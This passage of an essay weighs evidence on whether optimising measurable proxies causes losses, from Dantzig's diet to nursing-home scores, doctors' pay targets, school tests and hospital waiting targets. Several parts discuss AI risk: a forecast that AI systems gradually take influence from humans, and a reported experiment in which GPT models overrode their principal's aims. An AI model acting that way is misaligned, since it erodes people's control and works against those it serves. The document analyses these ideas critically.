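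These tests work less well for people who never formed richer values. Nguyen includes them in his definition, and some of the law school applicants may be among them. An applicant who adopts the rankings at 21 has no earlier view of a good legal career to go back to, and may be happy at a highly ranked firm. If this applicant has lost anything, it is probably an ideal loss, a career that would have suited them better if they had thought about what they wanted.

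## The case that measurement does more good than harm

Defenders of measurement can accept that all these things sometimes happen. They argue that people usually discover where a measure fails before it does much damage. They also point out that people who give up measuring have to rely on someone's judgement, which can fail too and is harder to check.

### Dantzig's diet

At the end of the 2010s, a sceptic on the forum LessWrong answered Christiano with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig. In 1947 Dantzig developed the simplex algorithm, which finds the highest or lowest value of a quantity within given limits. A few years later his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer plan his meals.

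In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls wanting to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. He measured fullness by the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. His wife, Anne, found the first menu weird but conceivable until he added that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as containing no water, so the model counted all of its weight as filling.

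Dantzig took vinegar off the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day. The next menu included two pounds of bran, and when he limited the bran, two pounds of molasses replaced most of it.

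In the sceptic's version, Dantzig gave up and went back to a common-sense diet. The sceptic thinks this is typical. People try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it doesn't work and stop using it there. Computers made calculation easy, but people went on caring about love and justice.

The end of Dantzig's own story supports the sceptic more. Anne got tired of the game, but she used some good ideas from the menus to plan a diet herself, and Dantzig lost 22 pounds on it. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) draws a similar lesson for AI. An incompletely stated problem can produce answers that are ridiculous or less obviously flawed, but they may still suggest options that nobody would otherwise have considered.

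One reply is that Dantzig's mistakes were unusually easy to catch. Nobody would drink 500 gallons of vinegar, but he might have spent years eating a menu with twice the healthy amount of salt. He also planned to eat the food himself, which his colleague Ray Fulkerson thought was crazy because they solved models to produce schedules for *other* people to follow. A head teacher who plans a timetable around test scores doesn't have to sit through the lessons, so is less likely to notice if something is wrong with them.

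A commenter on the sceptic's post added that early algorithms only gave advice, so people could explore their uses at almost no risk. A system that learns by trial and error has to act in the world before anyone can see how well it works, and its mistakes may be subtler. This difference is a good reason not to rely much on Dantzig's diet as a precedent, but it doesn't show that people will fail to catch the mistakes. Catching them may take more effort, or happen only after they have done more harm.

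*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, reports a broader precedent from Ben Garfinkel, who has written about risks from AI. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, though mostly about how measures go wrong, also grants that the world seems to have improved overall wherever metrics spread.

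This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that pursuing proxies usually makes people worse off in total. But science and medicine improved over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the gain came from measurement. The trend also doesn't rule out unmeasured losses, because people who live twice as long as their ancestors may still have lost something their ancestors valued.

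### No sign of it yet

The same sceptic pointed out that machine learning was already in wide use by 2019, and saw no particular evidence of the drift that Christiano predicted. If the drift were gradual, some of it should already have been visible.

Commenters suggested two early signs. One was public concern about biased algorithms, since fairness is hard to measure and designers tend to leave it out. The other was Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms, in maximising clicks, make their users more predictable, for example by making their politics more extreme. The commenter who quoted Russell added that Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who worked at Facebook, said the company had since changed this.

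Neither example is strong without a comparison. Judges and lenders were biased before they had algorithms, so a biased algorithm makes things worse only if it is less fair than the people it replaced. Russell's claim needs data on how users' views would have changed without the algorithm. If LeCun was right, Facebook is also an example of a company correcting a problem.

Another answer, from one commenter, was that Christiano's argument applied only once AI was responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. That explains why nobody saw the drift in 2019, but it also means that decades of good results before then would hardly count against the argument.

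The sceptic also asked why anyone should single out ease of measurement, since machine learning in 2019 had several weaknesses and someone could write an alarming story about any of them. It needed huge datasets, so it was less useful for national economies, which provide at most a few hundred yearly or quarterly figures, than for predicting what shoppers would buy. It was also poor at learning cause and effect.

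A commenter replied that the other weaknesses would probably disappear as the technology improved. He also expected AI to learn to do what people mean, but thought this improvement was the most likely to fail. He was at least right that the need for a special dataset would shrink, since language models now do many tasks for which nobody collected one. They are also much better at following loosely worded requests, which is some evidence for the sceptic.

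### Are cleverer agents worse agents?

Hanson, the economist who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the fragility of value, also objected to Christiano's argument. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he argued that economists have written extensively about agents who don't do what their principals want, and have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal.

A principal can't see everything an agent knows and does. An agent can use this to earn more than the principal would otherwise have to pay, an extra that economists call an agency rent. The principal may also get less than a perfectly loyal agent would have delivered. Some AI researchers now apply these ideas to language models. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines agency loss as the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does.

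Hanson thinks such losses probably grow roughly in proportion to what the agent achieves. Suppose a perfectly loyal adviser would make a landowner £100,000 a year, and the real one makes £90,000. If a more capable adviser doubles both the potential gain and the shortfall, the shortfall rises from £10,000 to £20,000, but the landowner gets £180,000 instead of £90,000. The landowner would be worse off than before only if the new shortfall were more than £110,000, eleven times the old one.

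His own example is a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom. He doubts the child would be better off with stupider advisers. Christiano replied that the child is worse off when the kingdom next door acquires much smarter ones. To keep up, the child has to hand over more and more decisions they can't understand, and ends up with little say even if each choice of adviser is sensible.

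Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that advisers do sometimes overthrow their rulers. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, he argued that Hanson relied on institutions strong enough to punish a disloyal agent. Commenters under the post suggested testing part of this by checking whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, but nobody had the figures. If advisers don't depose child rulers more often, a gap in ability between principal and agent may matter less than Armstrong feared.

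Carlier and Davidson tried to find out whether economic theory predicts larger losses when the agent is more capable than the principal. They searched the literature and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, such as a large firm exploiting its customers' mistakes.

The usual models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. A fully rational principal who knew this would never hire an agent who would leave them worse off than hiring nobody. The models therefore rule out such a loss by assumption, so they can't be evidence that it won't happen.

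Carlier and Davidson illustrate the gap with an example from Russell. Someone asks a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that works fast but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to model a principal who, not knowing about such a reaction, rewards an agent for causing it. He thought economists rarely bother because the conclusion is so immediate.

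The theory doesn't predict whether losses grow with the agent's advantage or stay small. It does suggest that rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and such tasks may become more common as AI improves. Competition between agents reduces rents, and there could be a lot of competition because AI systems are easy to copy.

Hanson disagreed in the comments under Carlier and Davidson's post. He wrote that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had every reason to build better models if the ones that ignored this failed to explain a large share of real problems. He said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lay with people who thought AI was radically different. Carlier and Davidson agreed that ignorance on this scale would break with past experience, but thought it would follow fairly naturally from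 a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

There is very little direct evidence. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, who gave GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4 an online shopping task in which their principal's aims conflicted with what the models had learned to prefer. Both overrode the principal. GPT-4 stuck more closely to its earlier training, while GPT-3.5 responded more to what the principal could observe. Results from two models, both now long out of date, aren't enough to establish a trend.

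Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his story did not need unusually large rents. In his view, ordinary rents make AI systems richer and more influential over time, and the harm comes from the effect on people's share of influence or from a later conflict. Agency rents would not include that harm. For example, if a gardener does honest work, saves up for a gun and shoots her employer, economists would not record a high agency rent. Hanson's objection therefore works best against people who expect AI to make daily life worse by doing its assigned jobs badly.

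### Judgement without measures

An employer who stops measuring something still has to decide whom to promote and what to fix. *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* argues that measurement is valuable because it checks people's intuitions, which are often wrong, and lets them rely less on trust. For example, a boss might feel sure that one manager is the worst on the team, then find that her division keeps succeeding and few of her staff leave.

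Measurement can also reveal costs that are hidden in people's judgements. In 1945 the economist George Stigler worked out a diet that met the American nutritional standards of the time for $39.93 a year, at 1939 prices. The simplex algorithm later found one just 24 cents cheaper. According to *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem*, the low-cost diets that professional dietitians recommended cost two or three times as much, because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of different foods. Stigler didn't want anyone to eat his diet, but it showed for the first time roughly how much of a poor family's food budget went on things other than nutrition. He also noticed that a slightly higher budget could buy a lot more variety.

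*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of what happens when firms start to measure more. Its data covered 28 plants in 17 large, family-owned firms that wove cotton cloth in India. Consultants spent a month in every experimental plant diagnosing problems with 38 standard management practices. They then spent four more months in a randomly chosen treatment group, helping managers adopt the practices.

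Many of the practices in the management consulting package involved keeping records. Managers logged individual defects, analysed them by loom, shift and design, and recorded why machines had broken down. The package also included performance-based incentives for workers and managers, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*.

Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control plants, though a 2011 draft put the rise at 11%. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that defects fell by about a third, stocks fell by about a sixth and output rose by 9.4%. The estimated gain in profit was about $325,000 a year, and the consultants thought the same help would have cost a firm about $250,000. Within three years, the firms that received the full treatment had also opened more plants.

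Bloom and Patnaik (2018), in *Management practices and productivity in India*, say that many owners had seen no need for quality control because they believed their cloth was as good as their local competitors'. They may have been right about their competitors, but the fall in defects shows how much they had been missing, which nobody could have told them without a record of defects.

Bloom and colleagues found in their 2011 draft that the owners of these firms gave their plant managers more power over hiring, pay and investment, largely because better information made it easier to check on the managers. This goes against the common worry that measuring people's work leaves them less room to use their own judgement.

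The trial has limits, some of which Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. The sample was small, and the firms volunteered. Of the 66 that the consultants contacted, 34 were interested and 17 took part, although these 17 were similar to the rest on recorded characteristics. The practices were introduced as a package, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from measuring, from the incentives or from a tidier factory.

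The main results, on productivity, defects and stocks, are also ones that an owner would care about. A weaver might have been more tired at the end of a shift, or enjoyed the work less, without any effect on them. Workers may also have gained something that the main results do not include, since tidier floors were supposed to reduce accidents. The trial is good evidence that measurement can create a great deal of value for a firm, but it does not rule out losses in things that were not measured.

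It also tested moderate pressure on badly managed plants. These plants probably had a lot of slack, like the lower starting point in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. A factory that already recorded every defect and then doubled its workers' bonuses might get a very different result.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants in 2017 and reported in *Do management interventions last?* (2020) that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The treatment plants still used many more of the practices than the control plants did, and firms had copied many of them to their other plants. The most common explanations for dropping a practice included a manager leaving and directors lacking time, so most practices were not dropped because people had discovered that a measure was bad.

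Judgement still beats measurement in some jobs. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters, who make many excellent decisions without metrics. *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* accepts this, but advises people not to rely on intuition to decide where their intuition works.

### A loss that nobody can check

A critic of the Indian trial could insist that the weavers lost something no record would show, and no result could prove the critic wrong. The same objection can be made to any measure. If a survey finds that pupils in a heavily tested school enjoy reading as much as ever, someone can reply that surveys don't capture real enjoyment. A supporter of the tests can just as easily claim an unmeasured gain, such as confidence from mastering something hard, and then neither side can settle the matter.

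To avoid this, someone who claims a loss should name the value, describe how an outsider could check it, and choose a baseline. A critic of the school might name the ability to play an instrument. A visiting musician could listen to twenty pupils chosen at random from that school and twenty from a similar school that doesn't use the tests, without knowing which school each pupil attends. If the critic instead compares the school with the best music teaching the same money could buy, they are claiming only an ideal loss.

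The check can be rough. *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* quotes Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement, who counts something as a measurement "if it tells you more than you knew before". By that standard, twenty minutes of recorder playing would be enough. The essay also warns that an adequate measure may not be worth obtaining, so the lack of one doesn't prove that a value is safe.

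Defenders of the original claim can fairly object that this demand favours whatever is easy to name. Scott's foresters could not have said what their spruce trees were taking from the soil until the second crop failed. In such cases, an outsider can at least check whether the conditions for a loss exist. If a school has added two afternoons of reading practice without lengthening the week, it has taken that time from something else, which the old timetable will show. People can then argue about how much it was worth.

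Christiano's forecast is harder to check, because rising wealth and inconclusive public arguments would fit both the forecast and a world in which nothing was wrong. A defender could name human control as the value at stake, ask a ministry to work without its AI systems for a month, and compare the result with the same exercise five years earlier. If the ministry coped just as well, that would be evidence against the forecast, although anyone who thinks the forecast applies only to an economy run almost entirely by AI could still say it was too early to tell.

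## Does unmeasured work suffer when measured work is rewarded?

Researchers have studied nursing homes, doctors' surgeries, schools and factories to see what happened to one part of the work when another part began to be rewarded. The economists' model of competing tasks predicts that the unrewarded part will suffer if the two are substitutes and improve if they are complements.

### Published scores for nursing homes

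In 2002 the US government began to publish quality scores for nursing homes, first in six pilot states in April and then nationwide in November. The scores, part of its Nursing Home Quality Initiative, covered selected clinical measures, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Families could now compare homes, so a home with bad scores risked losing business, although good scores earned no bonus.

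Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the dimensions of quality the government reported and got worse on those it didn't. She found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have moved effort from the unreported dimensions to the reported ones.

A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, gives a better idea of where the effort came from. It covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors check about 190 items, grouped into quality of care, quality of life and administration, and issue a citation for each item that falls below a minimum standard. The new scores came mostly from the first group. Families could already look up citations but found them hard to compare, so citations on the other items served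 as a rough measure of quality outside the scores.

Lu compared the change in citations after April in the pilot states with the change over the same months in states that had not yet started the programme. Citations in the two groups had followed parallel trends until April. They then rose in the pilot states and fell in the others. She estimates that the programme added about 1.2 citations per inspection. The additional citations were for quality of life and administration. Citations for unreported items within quality of care hardly changed.

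Lu also tested five of the published measures. Homes clearly improved on two, the share of residents who were bedridden and the share with bladder or bowel problems. The share with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. She suggests that some of the other measures were too hard to improve, since even the best nursing can't help a resident who can no longer move to manage daily activities alone.

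Economists have proposed hiring people who already care about the unmeasured part of a job, and nonprofit homes offer a partial test. Nonprofits can't pay out profits to owners, so according to one theory, they should skimp less on quality that customers can't see. They had fewer citations overall, but when the scores came out, they responded the same way as for-profit homes. Those that depended more on donations tended to do worse on the unreported items, perhaps because donors, too, mostly saw the published scores.

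### A more favourable result from the same programme

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*, followed 13,683 nursing facilities from 1999 to 2005. They used the clinical records of patients recovering after a hospital stay to check aspects of care that the government did not report publicly. Overall, both reported and unreported care improved after public reporting began. Unreported care improved most in homes that scored well on the published measures or improved sharply on them. In low-scoring homes, it stayed the same or got worse.

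The results probably differ mainly because the researchers looked at different kinds of unreported care. Werner and her colleagues checked unreported aspects of clinical care, and the published scores also covered clinical care. A nurse who examines a patient for one clinical problem may well notice another. Lu's extra citations were for things like quality of life, which can require the same nurse to be somewhere else. Her data support this explanation, because unreported clinical care in her homes did not get worse either. She tentatively suggests that two effects cancelled out there, because some unreported tasks shared work with the reported ones and others competed with them for nurses' time.

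Lu's data still show no change, while the other study found an improvement. Some of this difference may be due to timing, since Lu's companion paper covers only the first few months and Werner and her colleagues followed homes for about three years after publication. The comparisons also differ. Lu could compare pilot states with others, while Werner and her colleagues measured the overall improvement from before to after publication, which may include progress that homes would have made anyway.

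A third study gives some reason to suspect this. *Does information matter* used data from the same years but compared pilot with non-pilot states, and found that the programme was generally unrelated to quality, although homes facing more competition improved more than those facing less. It also found little effect on families' choices, whereas Lu found that demand had become sensitive to the scores. If families mostly ignored the scores, homes may have responded because they expected to lose customers or because a bad result would be embarrassing. In a government survey of the pilot states, cited in the companion paper, 88% of homes had heard of the initiative.

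Inspections are an imperfect check too. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a 2025 working paper, finds that nursing homes respond strongly to an inspection but that nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends. Inspection ratings therefore probably make homes look better than they are on an ordinary day, though they still help to tell better homes from worse ones. Lu's comparison between states is fairly safe from this bias, unless homes in the pilot states also changed how hard they prepared for inspectors. Later data are harder to use because in 2008 the government introduced a five-star rating that relies heavily on citations, as Lu (2023) told a US Senate committee, so citations no longer work as a held-out measure.

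### Paying family doctors for targets

In 2004 the UK began to pay general practitioners (family doctors) for meeting quality targets. The Quality and Outcomes Framework linked up to 25% of their income to 146 indicators, 76 of them clinical. The government included so many partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things. A practice earned points once it met a target for more than a minimum share of patients, usually 40%, and earned more as that share rose, up to a maximum threshold. In 2007 a practice with every point would have received about £31,000 per doctor.

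Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to study care outside the scheme. They began with 428 possible indicators and rejected those that other changes, such as new medical evidence, might have affected. That left 42, of which the scheme rewarded 23. The other 19 covered similar work, such as cholesterol tests for patients whose condition was not in the scheme. Doran and colleagues left out patients who had a second condition for which the same test earned money.

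The scheme began everywhere at once, so there were no unpaid practices to compare. The researchers instead projected each indicator forward from its trend between 2000 and 2003, and counted how many ended up clearly above or below the projection:

| Indicators | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 23 rewarded | 22 above, none below | 14 above, 6 below |
| 9 unrewarded tests and measurements | 2 above, 1 below | 1 above, 7 below |
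| 10 unrewarded prescribing decisions | 2 above, 3 below | 1 above, 4 below |

Neither unrewarded group as a whole had moved away from its trend after one year. By the third year both were below trend, tests and measurements by 5.6%. Doran and colleagues think doctors may have focused on the patients who brought in money. They also mention that on-screen prompts during consultations drew doctors' attention to the rewarded tasks.

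Yet hardly any of this care was worse than before the scheme. In 2002–3, practices had an up-to-date cholesterol record for 30.7% of patients with peripheral arterial disease, which the scheme did not cover. Four years later they had one for 53.7%. If the earlier trend had continued, the figure would have been about 64%. These patients missed part of an improvement they might otherwise have had, but there was no actual loss in Neth's sense because testing still increased.

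The projections may be too high, because a trend can't go on rising forever. Six of the *rewarded* indicators also ended below projection, and it is hard to believe that paying for a test made doctors do it less. For people with diabetes, the old trend would have taken records of creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, to 97%, but practices reached 93.8%. They had probably started to run out of patients they could easily test. This could also explain part of the unrewarded shortfall, but it is a poor explanation for patients with arterial disease, nearly half of whom still had no recent cholesterol record. Doran and colleagues also checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, all before the scheme began, and found only small errors.

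Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For rewarded care, the median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above trend after one year but 0.7 above after three. For care that was never rewarded, the median was exactly on trend after one year and 1.9 points below after three. The figures for unrewarded care come from the same 19 indicators that Doran and colleagues studied, so they don't independently confirm the shortfall.

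Some studies in the review also found that when the scheme paid for an activity in one group of patients, such as advice on giving up smoking, doctors did more of it for other groups too. But patients surveyed reported slightly more trouble seeing the same doctor each time, and staff in many practices told interviewers that they were paying less attention to unrewarded care and to what patients wanted to discuss.

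Scotland dropped the scheme in 2016 while England kept it, providing a comparison group that had been missing when the scheme began. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (2023) reports that a year later, Scottish practices' recorded care had fallen relative to England's on 12 of 16 formerly rewarded indicators. This is good evidence that the payments had affected the care doctors gave, or at least the care they recorded. Tracking care that was never in the scheme would have made this a much better test of the competing-tasks model, because if the payments had been drawing effort away from that care, it should have recovered once they stopped.

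### Schools and the second test

A school test covers only a sample of what pupils should know, and teachers can learn what that sample usually includes. If the exam always asks about fractions with a drawing of a sliced pizza, pupils who have practised on pizzas may score well and still not know how to answer a question about a ruler. Researchers call it score inflation when scores rise by more than the learning they are supposed to show. They usually detect it with a separate test of the same subject that teachers have not prepared pupils for.

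Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) examines test-based accountability in Chicago's schools. From 1996–97 the city put schools with low scores on probation and made some pupils who failed repeat a year. Maths and reading scores rose sharply relative to both Chicago's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. But the policy produced no gain for younger pupils on Illinois's state exam, which had much lower stakes. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests that the gains on the city's test came from skills specific to that test and from pupils trying harder.

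The younger pupils made no gain on the second test, but they were apparently no worse at reading than they would have been otherwise, although the city believed they were better. The evidence for a loss comes from science and social studies, where the results had no consequences. Jacob concluded that teachers had shifted their effort away from these subjects. He also found that schools placed more pupils in special education and held more back before they reached the grades where the tests counted. Both practices could raise scores without anyone learning more.

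Randomised trials avoid the problem of finding a comparable city. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on a scheme in rural Kenya that offered teachers prizes for their schools' exam results, with a penalty for pupils who didn't sit the exams. Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The prizes seem to have improved pupils' exam technique and had very little other effect, good or bad.

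*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a much better result from a trial in government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where teachers earned a bonus for improvements in maths and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the comparison schools by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which did not count towards the bonus.

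The difference between India and Kenya seems to lie in what teachers did when they turned up. Teachers in both countries were often absent, and the bonuses didn't change that, so spare time alone doesn't seem to explain it. The Indian teachers reported setting more homework and giving extra lessons outside normal hours, so they could teach more maths without teaching less science. Better reading would also have helped pupils in both unrewarded subjects. The design of the tests may have mattered too. The Indian tests included unfamiliar questions that pupils could answer only if they understood the material, and pupils whose teachers could earn bonuses did better on those as well. In Kenya the prizes depended on the ordinary government exams, which teachers already knew how to prepare for.

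### Secret inspectors in a factory

Researchers can rarely track everything a teacher or nurse does, but a factory worker's job is simpler. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Chinese factories where managers normally tracked only how much each worker produced. The researchers introduced a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. The workers therefore had no reason to change how they worked for the inspectors, which makes this the cleanest held-out measure in any of these studies.

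Hong and colleagues collected more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers in the experiment. For their basic pay, some workers earned a flat wage and others already earned a piece rate, a fixed sum for each item. According to the 2013 version of the paper, the bonus led workers on flat wages to produce much more, and the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers on piece rates produced only a little more, and the quality of their work didn't change. The published version also finds a statistically significant fall in quality only among those on flat wages.

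Hong and colleagues predicted from a theoretical model that the effects would be stronger for workers on flat wages. The earlier worked example shows roughly why. When the tasks are substitutes, a bonus of 0.5 halves a flat-wage worker's effort on the unmeasured task. A worker who already earns a bonus of 1 has stopped doing that task, so a further 0.5 can't reduce effort on it. The further 0.5 also raises effort on the measured task by only 0.5, compared with 0.67 for the flat-wage worker.

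If something like this happened in the factories, the steady quality of the piece-rate workers is not very reassuring, because the damage could have been done before the experiment began. Checking this would require comparing the quality of the two groups' work before the bonus, allowing for the different things they may have been making. The same doubt applies to any study that adds a reward to a job where people already had strong reasons to improve the same measure.

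### Does the pattern fit the prediction?

The results point in several directions:

| Setting | Unrewarded work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US nursing homes, inspections | Quality of life and administration | Fell |
| US nursing homes, inspections | Other clinical care | Unchanged |
| US nursing homes, patient records | Other clinical care | Rose overall, but not in low-scoring homes |
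| UK general practice | Tests and measurements | Rose, but by less than the earlier trend |
| UK general practice | Prescribing | Slightly below trend |
| Chicago schools | Science and social studies | Fell, in the effort teachers gave them |
| Chicago schools | Younger pupils' results on a low-stakes exam | Unchanged |
| Kenyan schools | Results on other exams | Unchanged |
| Indian schools | Science and social studies | Rose |
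| Chinese factories, flat wage | Quality of goods | Fell |
| Chinese factories, piece rate | Quality of goods | Unchanged |

The table contradicts both the strong claim that unrewarded work always gets worse and the opposite view that good workers look after the whole job whatever they are paid for. The share of rows in which unrewarded work got worse is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens, because several rows come from the same study and researchers probably look for neglected work where they already suspect it.

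Most of the rows fit the idea of substitutes and complements, but some are easy to fit once the results are known. For example, one can say afterwards that science must have complemented reading in India and competed with it in Chicago. The model is useful only if someone can tell which tasks are substitutes and which are complements before looking at the results. The factory experiment comes closest to meeting that condition, because fast work and careful work obviously compete for the same minutes, and the theory also predicted which workers would respond more. The nursing-home results are reasonable support too, since one could have guessed that clinical tasks would have more in common with each other than with administration.

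General practice fits this explanation less well. Cholesterol tests for patients with arterial disease fell well short of their trend, although a doctor used to ordering them for heart patients should find them easier to remember. The studies of smoking advice suggest that habits do spread in this way. But the two groups of patients may have competed for the doctor's attention, which on-screen prompts directed towards the heart patients. If so, whether two tasks are substitutes depends partly on how an organisation arranges the work.

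Time is a similar issue in the India and Chicago studies, because two subjects need not compete if teachers can add hours. In a useful next trial, researchers would offer the same bonus in schools with and without spare hours and record in advance which subjects they expect to suffer, something none of these studies did.

All of these studies also depend on a researcher being able to measure what the reward left out. Even the citations for quality of life record only failures to meet a minimum standard. A nurse who no longer has ten minutes to talk with a lonely resident breaks no rule and would not appear in any of the data. In the nursing homes Lu studied, the work least like the published measures suffered most, which is some reason to worry that such conversations suffer too. But the gains in India spread to subjects that nobody was paying for, so it would be rash to assume that work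 researchers can't measure always fares worse than work they can.

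## Is the total worse, or only the unmeasured part?

If a nursing home cuts back on conversation to improve its clinical scores, its residents may still be better off overall, provided the better care is worth more to them than the lost conversation. Nobody can add up everything a resident cares about, but researchers can sometimes observe an outcome that matters much more to people than the target does, such as patients' survival or former pupils' earnings. These outcomes reflect both good and harm from the target that nobody thought to measure. They still don't capture total value, since a death rate, for example, leaves out the fear a patient felt during a night on a trolley.

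In Neth's model, nothing changes except the optimisation, so "before the target" and "without the target" mean the same thing. Real hospitals and schools also change for other reasons, so most of the studies below compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the target. A shortfall against that estimate is usually the best available evidence of an actual loss. This standard is tougher than a comparison with the past, and under it the British doctors who tested more patients than before, but fewer than the trend predicted, may have caused an actual loss after all.

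### A time limit in emergency departments

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed it in a given week was also fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned for treating an average one. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye quote a medical student who complained that managers would appear when a patient had been in the department for nearly three and a half hours and want him moved out, even if he was having a heart attack.

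The hospital waiting-time target was a clear case of optimising a proxy under strong pressure. Patients dislike waiting, but they go to hospital mainly to get better, and the target did not measure whether they did.

The target began everywhere in England at once, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it, so researchers could not compare hospitals with and without the target, or waits before and after it. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, instead used the huge spike in departures just before the four-hour mark. They assumed the target had no effect on patients who left within three hours or stayed for well over six. From those patients they estimated how many people would have left at each point in between without the target, and how many of them would have died.

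The target shortened the stay of affected patients by an estimated 21 minutes on average. For patients who would otherwise have stayed beyond four hours but now left in time, the average reduction was 59 minutes. Doctors also admitted about 12% more of the affected patients to a ward. These extra admissions did not lead to more procedures or longer hospital stays, so many of them seem to have been a way to meet the four-hour target. They still raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

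So the target distorted medical decisions, as its critics said. But deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients, or 0.4 percentage points. Their risk of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, so most of the gain lasted, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*. The institute estimates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone.

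Gruber and colleagues give two reasons to think that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved these lives. Patients with the most serious conditions had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in mortality, although the target made them no more likely than others to get an extra admission. And when the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but saved about as many lives. *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*, published by Scimex, describes a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England that linked waits of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed. This also suggests that shorter waits save lives, although the study was observational and sicker patients may simply have waited longer.

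The main risk to the result is that staff may have hurried the patients who were most likely to survive anyway. Gruber and colleagues found little sign of this. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories than those who still stayed past the limit, and about the same predicted risk of death. Staff also had little opportunity to choose, because a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit at any time and about as many doctors on duty.

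On survival, the target produced a gain and no actual loss. It probably left an ideal loss, because a hospital aiming directly at patients' health would not have admitted people just to meet the time limit. Even with that waste, Gruber and colleagues put the cost of each extra year of life at about $43,000, slightly above the range that British officials normally accept and well below the usual American benchmark of around $100,000.

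The target worked partly because shorter waits, the proxy, also helped cause what people wanted. They help patients with urgent conditions, whatever a manager's reasons for shortening them. The departments also seem to have had room to improve.

### Shorter queues for operations

England also set targets for non-emergency operations. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for hospital admission, and then cut the limit in stages to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results and could dismiss the managers of hospitals that did badly. Scotland, which had just gained control of its own health service, did not adopt this regime.

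*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England and Scotland from 1997 to 2004. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded fell by 55 days. Hospitals did not seem to achieve this by neglecting other patients. There was no clear effect on emergency admissions or length of stay, and non-emergency admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, where they were falling.

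The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission also fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a low base of about 1.7%. The hospital figures don't support crediting the targets with this fall too. If the targets were saving lives, mortality should have fallen most in the hospitals under most pressure to meet them, but Propper and colleagues found no relationship between pressure and mortality.

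They did find a relationship between pressure and manipulation. They measured pressure as the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients over the next quarter. It also removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more, which stopped their waits from counting. Some of the removals may have been justified, since lists include people who have moved away or had their operation elsewhere. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of quality cover only patients whom hospitals treated. Those measures would miss anyone who left the list and never had an operation.

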